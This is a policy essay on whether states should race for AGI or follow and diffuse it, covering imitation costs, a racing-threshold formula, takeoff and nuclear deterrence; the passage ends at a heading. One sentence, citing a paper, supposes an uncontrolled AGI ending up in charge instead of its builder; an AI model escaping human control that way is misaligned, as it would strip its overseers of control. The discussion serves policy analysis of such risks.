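# Fast-Follower Strategy in AI: The Case for Imitation and Diffusion When AGI May Not Be Decisive

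## What is a fast-follower strategy in AI?

A fast-follower strategy in artificial intelligence (AI) is the policy of letting others reach a new capability first, then reproducing it quickly and more cheaply. The follower avoids much of the cost of finding out what works and can spend the savings on putting the technology to use. Both firms and states can follow, though governments do so indirectly, through the laboratories they fund, the companies they favour and the uses they pay for. Most writing on the subject concerns China, but the reasoning applies to any state that could build advanced AI models and has to decide how hard to try to be first.

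The opposing view is that being first matters more than anything else, because one country will build a system so capable that its rivals can never catch up. On this view, the money a state saved by following would not make up for losing. The case for following rests on doubts that any lead would be so decisive, and sometimes simply on a lack of money to compete for first place.

### Frontier, lag and diffusion

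The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building the next ones. That work takes a great deal of compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Catching up usually takes less. Sytsma (2026) explains in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that once someone has demonstrated a capability, better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge tend to lower the cost of reproducing it.

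Followers in AI can also take shortcuts. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This gives the developer some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the work behind it. Another is to start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The lag is the time between a leader reaching a capability and a follower matching it.

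Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, government and armed forces. It takes more than access to the technology. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University gave the example of electricity. Factory owners at first swapped their central steam engine for an electric dynamo and gained little. Productivity rose only after they rebuilt the factory floor so that each machine drew its own power. Ding expects AI to need several decades of similar reorganisation, though he allows that AI systems that help improve AI might shorten that period.

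### AGI and the idea of a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the economists Korinek and Suh define it as AI that can perform every task humans can. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) cites both and bases its model on the stricter definition, treating AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Forecasts depend on the definition, since someone who expects AGI late may only be using a stricter one. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which implies wide application more than a single threshold.

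Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which many writers call superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years. One route to a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do the same work better, and progress accelerates without matching growth in chips.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the phrase in 2014 in terms of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In a RAND report, Sytsma adds a slower possibility, decisive economic advantage, in which a lead widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer contest it. Better AI leads to wider use, which brings experience and income, and the income buys more chips. This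 process doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An ordinary first-mover advantage, by contrast, is temporary. Much of the debate about following concerns which of these an early lead in AGI would be.

### Three choices

A state can race for the frontier, follow closely behind it, or buy what others build and concentrate on applying it.

Racing means paying to build the next leading model before anyone else does. In the United States, private companies carry most of the cost, and the government helps by easing data centre construction and restricting rivals' access to chips. In April testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) put the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion.

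A fast follower keeps laboratories good enough to reproduce a new capability soon after it appears, on a smaller budget. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion across three years, according to Chan, which is less than Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. Huang Ping, a public policy scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, has argued for this position on principle. *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Sinification's summary of his essay, describes the approach as going "from 1 to 10, not 0 to 1", meaning that the government should create demand for commercial applications rather than put a disproportionate share of its money into basic research.

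Buying and applying means doing without a frontier laboratory. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, recommend this to middle powers, the advanced economies below the rank of the United States and China. They argue that these countries can still compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. The plan's weakness is that a buyer that loses access to foreign models has nobody who can build one, unlike a close follower. Chatham House, the British policy institute, warns that a middle power that aligns itself with one AI superpower is betting on that superpower's continued willingness to supply it. Yet in an interview that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leicht argues that allied democracies should jointly build their own frontier models, at a cost of something like $500 billion over four years. Spread evenly, that is about $125 billion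 a year, under a fifth of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026, although the companies' spending also pays for the computing that serves their customers.

These choices overlap. A state that adapts a foreign open-weight model for its hospitals is partly buying and partly following, and a follower only a few weeks behind is hard to tell from a racer.

### Two doubts and a budget

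A government that could afford to race may choose not to because it doubts that AGI will come soon. If AGI is decades away, a lead in today's models will be gone long before it matters, and the government loses little by letting others pay for the steps in between. This doubt justifies following for now, but being first may still matter eventually. The government therefore has reason to spend money on keeping the option to race later, in case AGI comes sooner than expected.

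Another government may expect AGI quite soon and still think it tolerable to arrive second, because rivals might copy the result quickly or most of the gain might come from using AGI widely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, concedes that with AGI, a state might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy, without having led its development. Doubt that AGI will be decisive justifies following even if AGI is close. The strategy then depends on diffusion, because a state that neither leads nor applies the technology well gains nothing by waiting.

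A government can be wrong to doubt that AGI will arrive soon and still be right to doubt that it will be decisive. This could happen if AGI arrived early but progress afterwards stayed gradual. A fast takeoff threatens both doubts, because a six-month lag would then mean a much larger gap in ability. The case for following is strongest for a government that holds both doubts. A government that expects AGI soon and believes it will be decisive has no case for following, though it may lack the means to lead.

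For most states, that shortage is a separate and sufficient reason to follow, whatever they think about AGI. An article in American Affairs argues that only the United States and China can realistically muster the talent, data, energy and compute that frontier work now requires. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match either country across the whole range from chips to applications.

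China is hard to classify because it may be following both out of doubt that AGI will be decisive and out of scarcity. Chan attributes the Chinese emphasis on efficiency and adoption to limited compute and capital as well as to Beijing's priorities. If scarcity is the main reason, China will start to race once chips become plentiful, but if doubt is, it will keep following. The two motives look alike from outside, and China's large programme to make its own advanced chips is consistent with either.

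### How "first to AGI wins" took hold in Washington

Transformer's article traces the belief to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed American technology and defence circles. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was underprepared and called for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment, partly out of concern about AGI.

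After ChatGPT, three ideas spread together among officials: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who accepts all three will see little else as important as beating China to AGI. The best-known statements of this position are two essays from 2024. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar expansion of compute and energy. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed President Biden's senior officials wrote that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

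Transformer's account is not neutral. Its author co-wrote a paper against the race narrative, and the publication's main funder also funded some of the think tanks in the story. The article discloses both facts. The sequence of events is on the public record, but the suggestion that commercial interest did much to spread the belief is harder to prove, because some of the people involved had sincere and much older worries. Jason Matheny, for example, studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on the commission and later in the White House.

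The belief became somewhat less influential under President Trump. His AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, diffusion is the goal for the leader too. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) found that factions in Washington still disagreed over whether to pursue military victory, economic victory or a mixture in which the great powers trade access to AI for allegiance.

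Critics of racing worry mainly about race risk, the chance that competition leads developers to cut back on safety or states to attack or sabotage one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) assumes that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a state that values being first above everything will leave itself less time for safety research and have more reason for secrecy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that states afraid of being subjugated by a rival's AI would consider both sabotage and military strikes.

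### A follower before DeepSeek

Many Americans first paid attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released its R1 model, but the description of China as a fast follower is older. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) examined 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022. Its data show that the length of China's lag depends on how it is measured. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (also called weights), in May 2020. Eleven months later, Huawei and its partners had a model with more parameters, PanGu-α, but they stopped training it after a little over a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used. Another company, Inspur, exceeded GPT-3's training computation in October 2021, seventeen months after OpenAI's announcement.

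In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding put China's lag at one and a half to two years on the measure that matters most, performance in tests. He attributed the lag to incentives. OpenAI and DeepMind could experiment without commercial targets, whereas Alibaba's and Tencent's labs had to show returns and invested in models like GPT-3 only after others had shown that the approach worked. That year, Ding, Xiao and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner made the argument to a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* essay on "the illusion of China's AI prowess". In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, Ding said on The New Bazaar that the essay had shown China was "still very much a fast follower".

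Ding meant this to calm American fears of being overtaken, not to recommend a strategy. He also doubted that China was good at putting copied technology to use, which is where a follower is supposed to benefit. He counted about 400 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, against about 100 in China. This is a rough indicator of how many places could train the ordinary engineers who adapt AI to particular uses. The count is more than three years old, but it points to a weakness in any follower's plan, since a country can stay close behind in research and still fail to use what it copies.

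### What the case for following depends on

The case for following depends first on how much copying saves, and on how likely an early and decisive AGI must be before the saving is no longer worth the risk. Weighing that risk requires a view on whether a lead in AGI would shrink or become entrenched, and the experience of states that followed in earlier technologies is part of the evidence. The case also depends on how far behind today's followers are, what they need from the leader, and what they gain by giving their own models away. Leaders may cut off the supply of chips or ideas when a follower comes close. If AI progress speeds up sharply, a comfortable lag could become permanent, so it matters whether a follower can afford a hedge that would work in time. Other countries are affected too, because a state content to come second might make a dangerous race less likely, or might only push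 the leader to move faster.

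## When does following pay better than racing?

Following pays better than racing when the money it saves is worth more than the chance of winning that the state gives up. Economists have measured how much imitation saves in ordinary industries. Each government has to guess its chance of winning the race to AGI and what winning would be worth, but simple arithmetic shows how large those guesses must be before racing makes sense.

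### What copying saves

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, made an early attempt to measure the cost of copying. They collected data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries on 48 new products and the cost and time needed to imitate them legally. They counted costs from applied research through factory construction to the marketing launch, including inventing around patents. As Mansfield reported in *R&D and Innovation* (1984), imitators spent on average about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long.

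A saving of a third is useful but modest, because a copier can skip some of the research but still has to build the plant and find customers. An AI follower likewise has to buy the chips to serve its users. But the saving varied considerably between products, and in none of those industries could a competitor download a finished product, as AI developers can download an open-weight model. The saving in AI could therefore be much larger.

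A follower has to start early to keep its lag short. Suppose a leader takes ten months to build a model. At the average ratio for time, a follower that begins copying on the day of release would finish seven months later. If it began four months before the release, working from published research and rumour, the lag would be three months.

Patents did little to slow imitators. They raised the estimated cost of imitation by less than 20 per cent for 23 of 33 products, though they at least doubled it for six. Competitors copied about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years. Innovators routinely brought out new products anyway, and followers depend on leaders to keep producing things worth copying.

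### Who profits from an invention

Copying helps a follower only if the leader can't shut it out of the market. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, describe how a pioneer might do that, for example by buying up scarce resources before rivals arrive or by winning customers who would find it costly to switch. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* adds network effects, which make customers prefer the product that others already use. He also doubts some of these defences. Technological leadership is hard to keep where progress is fast, because rivals get more chances to overtake the leader, and buying up resources rarely brings a large advantage. Advanced AI chips may be an exception, because governments can restrict their sale to rivals, which few ordinary pioneers could do.

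Followers save the cost of finding out what works, and they also gain when pioneers are slow to adapt to a change in technology. Lieberman notes that advisers often recommend a fast-follower strategy to established firms, which already have the factories and distribution to scale up quickly, while a start-up without these may do better as a pioneer. By analogy, following suits a large industrial economy better than a small country with one excellent laboratory.

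Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, calls such supporting capabilities complementary assets and argues that they often decide who profits. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner and launched it in the United States in 1973. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features, and two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. EMI lost its market lead within six years and soon left the business. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the failure of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover. IBM's personal computer, launched in 1981, was the opposite case. The machine used mostly standard parts, but IBM had a trusted name and published enough technical information to attract outside software developers. By mid-1983 buyers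 could choose from about 3,000 compatible products.

Teece applies this to countries too, warning that the United States could not expect to prosper by designing products that others manufactured, because where imitation is easy, most of the profits go to low-cost manufacturers. For AI, the equivalent of manufacturing capacity would be the engineers and reorganised companies that diffusion requires. But Teece's argument depends on the technology being easy to copy. An inventor that can keep its methods secret or enforce strong patents has time to build the other assets it needs.

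### How far copying can take a state

*Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962) makes the classic case that countries can benefit from industrialising late. It argues that backward countries did not simply repeat England's path, and could differ from it in speed as well as form. They could borrow advanced technology, and their institutions could make up for what they lacked. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, gives the examples of Germany, where large banks supplied the capital for industry, and Russia, where the state had to do more itself.

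Fishlow also points out that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the interests competing to control an interventionist state, and that failures were not central to his theory. Both omissions matter for a government that plans to direct AI spending. The money it saves on research could go to well-connected firms, and studying only the latecomers that succeeded makes the strategy look safer than it is.

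Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, put Gerschenkron's idea into a formal model in which every country eventually grows at the same rate as the technological frontier. The further a country falls behind, the more it can copy and the faster it grows, so it settles at a stable distance from the leader. Schools, management and access to credit determine that distance. To close the remaining gap, the country needs better institutions or innovation of its own.

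If AGI isn't decisive, following may be acceptable, since the follower is somewhat poorer than the leader but grows just as fast. The model assumes, though, that ideas keep flowing from the frontier to everyone else. A decisive advantage is one that stops this flow, so evidence from normal economic growth can't show how likely such an advantage is.

### A threshold for racing

Suppose a government has to choose once between racing and following. The following quantities matter:

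- q is the chance that AGI is decisive.
- p is the chance that the state wins if it races and AGI is decisive.
- W is the gain from winning, and X is the loss if another state wins.
- dC is the extra cost of racing compared with following.
- dV is the extra value a follower gets from diffusion if AGI is not decisive.

Assume that a follower never comes first, and that a racer that loses is no better off than a follower. The payoffs are then:

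| Choice | AGI is decisive | AGI is not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Race | pW − (1 − p)X − dC | −dC |
| Follow | −X | dV |

If AGI is decisive, racing is better than following by p(W + X) − dC, because a winner both makes the gain and avoids the loss. If AGI is not decisive, racing is worse by dC + dV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected advantage for racing of

qp(W + X) − (1 − q)dV − dC.

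Racing is better when this is above zero, which means when

**q > (dC + dV) / (p(W + X) + dV).**

In a purely illustrative case, dC = 6, dV = 4 and W + X = 200. At the average imitation cost that Mansfield reported, a dC of 6 would fit a racing programme costing about 17 that a follower could copy for 11. The threshold is 10/44, or about 0.23, if the state has a one-in-five chance of winning, and 10/14, or about 0.71, if its chance is one in twenty.

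In these examples, a government that thinks AGI will probably be decisive (q = 0.6) should race if p is 0.2 and follow if p is 0.05. If p is below 0.03, it should follow even if it is certain that AGI will be decisive, because the expected gain from racing doesn't cover the extra cost. A leader with p = 0.6 should race whenever q is above about 0.08. Two governments that agree on how likely AGI is to be decisive can therefore both be right to choose opposite strategies.

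The table below keeps dC and dV the same and varies the odds and the stakes. Each figure is the lowest q that would justify racing.

| Chance of winning (p) | W + X = 100 | W + X = 200 | W + X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | never | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The value of dV matters less. The formula gives a racer no benefit if AGI isn't decisive, but in practice leading companies earn money and may set standards for a while, and those gains offset the follower's. If the two cancel out, or if the follower is bad at diffusion, dV is zero and the thresholds fall from 0.23 to 0.15 and from 0.71 to 0.60. Ding told The New Bazaar that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity gains from abroad, so a follower that cuts itself off from foreign technology would probably also have a low dV.

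The assumption that a follower never comes first is also too strict, because followers sometimes leapfrog leaders. If a close follower has some chance of winning, p should be its chance when racing minus its chance when following. If those chances are 0.2 and 0.05, p is 0.15, and the threshold in the first example rises from 0.23 to 0.29.

### How bad would losing be?

The biggest weakness of the formula is X, the loss if a rival wins. If W is 100, the middle column of the table also puts X at 100. A government that thinks losing would mean permanent foreign domination might put X at 900, and then even a state with a one-in-twenty chance of winning should race if q is above 0.19. If X is large enough, almost any q justifies racing, so people who are quite unsure about AGI can still argue for a race.

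The same reasoning applies to disasters that racing might cause. Suppose racing adds two percentage points to the chance of an accident that is as bad as losing. At X = 900, this adds an expected loss of 18 to dC, which raises the threshold for the one-in-twenty state from 0.19 to 0.52. A government that worries about small chances of enormous losses has to count those from racing as well as those from losing the race. *Against racing to AGI* and other critiques of the race argue that the risks of racing are much larger than this, while advocates usually think that a responsible leader would reduce them.

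X also differs between states. A country that expects an ally to win might lose little by coming second, while a rival of the likely winner could lose its independence. If X is close to zero for the ally and W is still 100, racing with a one-in-twenty chance of winning is never worthwhile. Such a country would be wrong to adopt Washington's or Beijing's estimate of X.

If coming a close second is much better than coming last, racing would have some value even for a state that loses. But a fast follower might get much of the same benefit, since it would also be close behind.

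### What if q is wrong?

Nobody can measure q, but uncertainty about it doesn't by itself favour racing or following. The advantage of racing rises linearly with q, so only the average estimate matters. A government that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 can use 0.3. This changes if the government can learn more and switch later, because keeping that option open may justify some spending.

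Whether wrongly following or wrongly racing is the worse mistake depends on the state's chance of winning. In the example with p = 0.2, following is worse than racing by 34 if AGI is certain to be decisive, while racing is worse by 10 if AGI is certain not to be, so wrongly following is the worse mistake. With p = 0.05 the figures are 4 and 10, so wrongly racing is worse. Racing just in case is therefore poor advice for countries with little chance of winning.

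People may overestimate the value of being first. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery complain that journalists, consultants and even academics often treat first-mover advantages as almost automatic. Part of the problem is that market records may start with the first company that succeeded and leave out earlier pioneers that failed. A pioneer may also have won because it was unusually capable rather than early. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) notes that early studies found larger long-run market shares for first movers, but later work suggested that the larger shares might not lead to higher profits.

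All of this evidence is about companies selling products, though, so it is weak evidence about AGI. A government could also make the opposite mistake and set q too low by relying on past cases, where leads usually faded but no technology could improve itself.

Another easy mistake is to treat p and q as independent. In the formula, p is the chance of winning if AGI is decisive. If AGI is decisive because progress suddenly speeds up, a state that starts behind will have less time to overtake the leader than in a slow race. Its p could then be lower than its present position suggests, and a lower p favours following.

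### What the formula leaves out

Governments can also join an alliance instead of racing alone or following, as Leicht proposed for the democracies. Suppose four states each have a 0.05 chance of winning alone but 0.15 together, and each pays 3 instead of 6. Suppose also that W and X are each 100, the allies divide W equally, and a joint victory spares all of them the loss. The threshold for each state then falls from 0.71 to about 0.31. This works only if the allies trust one another to share the result, because a member shut out after the victory would suffer the loss despite having helped pay for another state's lead.

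An agreement not to race could be better still for a weak state, because it would reduce the chance of losing without the cost of racing. But a state with a small chance of winning gives up very little by promising not to race, while the leader gives up a lot. In the examples above, a leader with p = 0.6 would race at almost any serious estimate of q. It would need another reason to accept limits, such as fear of an accident, and a way to check that its rivals were complying.

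The formula's most worrying omission is sabotage. It implies that a state with p = 0.05 that puts q at 0.5 should follow, since racing would be worse by 3. But if the state also had a one-in-five chance of stopping the leader's project, and X is 100, the attempt would be worth 10 before subtracting losses from the attempt itself and from the leader's retaliation. The losses from retaliation could easily be far greater than 10. Even so, a state that thinks AGI will probably be decisive, and that it has almost no chance of getting there first, may not be content to follow.

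## Why might AGI not be decisive?

A government's choice between racing and following depends heavily on q, its estimate of the chance that AGI would be decisive. People who put q low usually doubt that a technical lead turns into power quickly, while those who put it high usually expect AI to speed up research so much that even a short lead would be worth many years of ordinary progress.

### How a lead could become decisive

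In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether the leading project gains a decisive advantage depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead over the next one. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other begins, and for a while it will have no competitor. If takeoff lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A takeoff lasting months could end either way.

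A technical lead is decisive only if the leader can turn it into power over other states. *Against racing to AGI* describes how advocates of racing expect this to happen. AGI systems would take over most labour, large groups of them would speed up economic and technological progress, and the leader would turn that superiority into military strength. This assumes that the leader can control its AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that if it can't, the AI itself could end up in charge. Even a decisive AGI might therefore not give its builder the advantage.

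In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead that he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the coalition's lead.

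If an intelligence explosion makes progress even faster, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, because superhuman hacking might shut down a rival's forces before the leader had deployed its AI widely. He admits nobody knows what might slow this down. The Gulf War is also a convenient example for his argument, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition's tanks and aircraft were already in service.

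The hacking part of the argument became more plausible in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), Mythos can find software vulnerabilities that the best human experts and earlier AI systems had missed. The bank warns that this could "widen capability asymmetries overnight" and put civilian systems such as finance, energy and health on the front line of conflicts between states. But finding vulnerabilities is still a long way from disabling a rival's armed forces, and defenders can use the same ability to repair their software.

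### Power may come from diffusion

Ding argues against a decisive lead on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that can improve most industries. In an interview published by EIG (2024), an American research group, he contrasted electric vehicles, which are important but have only one use, with electricity and AI. If a technology's value comes from thousands of organisations using it in different ways, inventing it first gives a country only a small part of the gains. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discussed in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), Ding argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on spreading new technologies widely.

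He applies this to policy in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), arguing that national security officials in Washington are preparing for a sprint to AGI that they expect to end within a few years, when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) explains why diffusion would matter even after someone built AGI. Whoever built it first would start to receive a stream of benefits, but would also face accidents, misuse and disruption.

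A follower that manages those costs better could therefore overtake the leader. Suppose AGI is worth 10 a year to each country, but the leader loses 4 of that to accidents while a follower that starts two years later loses only 2. Eight years after the leader started, both will have accumulated 48, and the follower will be ahead from then on. This works only if the leader doesn't use its two-year lead to stop the follower from starting.

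In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because building useful products and getting people to adopt them takes longer than improving AI methods. A laboratory may improve its model in months, but a hospital still has to test it and change how its staff work, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, places them among the sceptics and criticises this camp for having few hedges if it is wrong.

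So far, AI seems to be spreading slowly. JPMorganChase reported in May 2026 that the productivity gains needed to justify American investment had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing AI agents.

The best reply is that AGI would differ from electricity. An AI system that can do an engineer's work could redesign a factory, which a dynamo can't, and its owner could run thousands of copies. If so, the slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence about how quickly AGI would spread. Regulators and distrustful customers would still slow its adoption, but a government might not need to transform its whole economy to gain a military advantage. Slow diffusion therefore casts more doubt on quick economic dominance than on military dominance.

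The argument helps only a follower that is good at diffusion. A leader that was good at both innovation and diffusion would keep its advantage. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding also doubts that China is good at diffusion.

### Rivals may copy the lead away

Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he estimates that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to about two or three, even while the United States tightened its chip controls. He also cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at cybersecurity, and reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos itself.

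The comparison with GPT-5.5 shows that a lead in cyber ability can disappear quickly. But OpenAI is also American, so the comparison doesn't show how long a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up.

Aschenbrenner agrees that a leader's advantage can leak to rivals. He thought in 2024 that poor security at American laboratories made it trivial for China to steal their methods, and that a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher would let China start its own intelligence explosion. He concluded that the laboratories should improve their security, which would make copying harder. A leader could also keep its strongest models private, so that rivals had no outputs to distil. Even a successful thief would need enough chips to run the model at scale, and the copy would go out of date as the leader developed better models.

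The nuclear comparison offers only limited reassurance. The US monopoly lasted four years, longer than the lead Aschenbrenner thinks would bring complete dominance. But the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and chose not to use them to stop the Soviet programme, so its monopoly may have been harmless for reasons unrelated to its length.

### Ideas still need factories and institutions

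In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon explains what intelligence alone can't do. If AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would still have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and hide information from one another, and some of these problems have no perfect solution. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, however clever the planner.

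In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr adds that AI will probably become superhuman in some fields much earlier than in others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are too complex and too subject to chance for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even where AI helps, scientists need time to check its discoveries.

Military bureaucracy adds delays. Graylin says the American armed forces can take over 12 months to certify an AI model for national security work, and mentions reports that they planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model.

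AGI may not be decisive if it speeds up research but not the later stages of weapons development. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, four for research and design and six for construction, testing and training. If AGI makes only the research and design ten times faster, the weapon still takes 6.4 years. To produce it in one year, AGI would have to speed up the other stages by a factor of ten as well.

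Aschenbrenner expects robots to build more robots, the leader's economy to grow by tens of per cent a year, and its factories to turn out billions of drones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI experts are not necessarily experts on construction or manufacturing.

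This limit mostly doesn't apply to cyberattacks, since an attacker doesn't need a factory. That makes Mythos better evidence for Aschenbrenner's view than an AI system that designs excellent drones would be.

The same bottlenecks might help some followers. Graylin says China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, and JPMorganChase finds that the United States leads in chips but faces a widening energy gap with China. If factories and power stations are the main constraint, China could reach AGI second and still use it to build equipment sooner. A follower with little industry would not have this advantage.

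### Nuclear weapons may still deter

Fearon's main argument is that AGI won't undo the effects of nuclear weapons, which let a weak state destroy a strong state's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. In a nuclear confrontation, a state that cares more about the outcome can therefore hold out against a richer one.

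To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader in AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or block almost every weapon the rival launched. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them all at about the same time, without having tested the whole plan. If the rival had 200 launchers and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 per cent. The rival could lower that chance further by using decoys or moving missile submarines into inland lakes.

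Blocking the rival's weapons might be even harder, because the rival could use decoys, fire hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the leader's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, with better sensors to find the quietest submarines, millions of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon replies that states would respond to each advance with countermeasures, many of which don't require AGI. He allows one exception, that deterrence might fail if AGI could control people's minds, though he says nuclear war might not even be among the five biggest problems by then.

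Fearon has the stronger argument here, because an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success when even a few surviving weapons are enough for the defender to retaliate. His argument is weakest on cyberattacks, which could disable the systems a government uses to give launch orders. He recommends isolating those systems more strictly from outside networks. He also says any damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A state with a small or poorly hidden arsenal would be much less safe.

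Deterrence also protects less than a government might want. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, and that it could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A follower could fall far behind economically without any war, as in Sytsma's account of decisive economic advantage. Most states have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally's, so Fearon's argument is much more useful to China than to Brazil.

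A false belief in a decisive lead could be dangerous too. In his own chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible.

Followers might also try to stop a lead from becoming decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Mazarr doubts it would work, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike.

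### There may be no finish line

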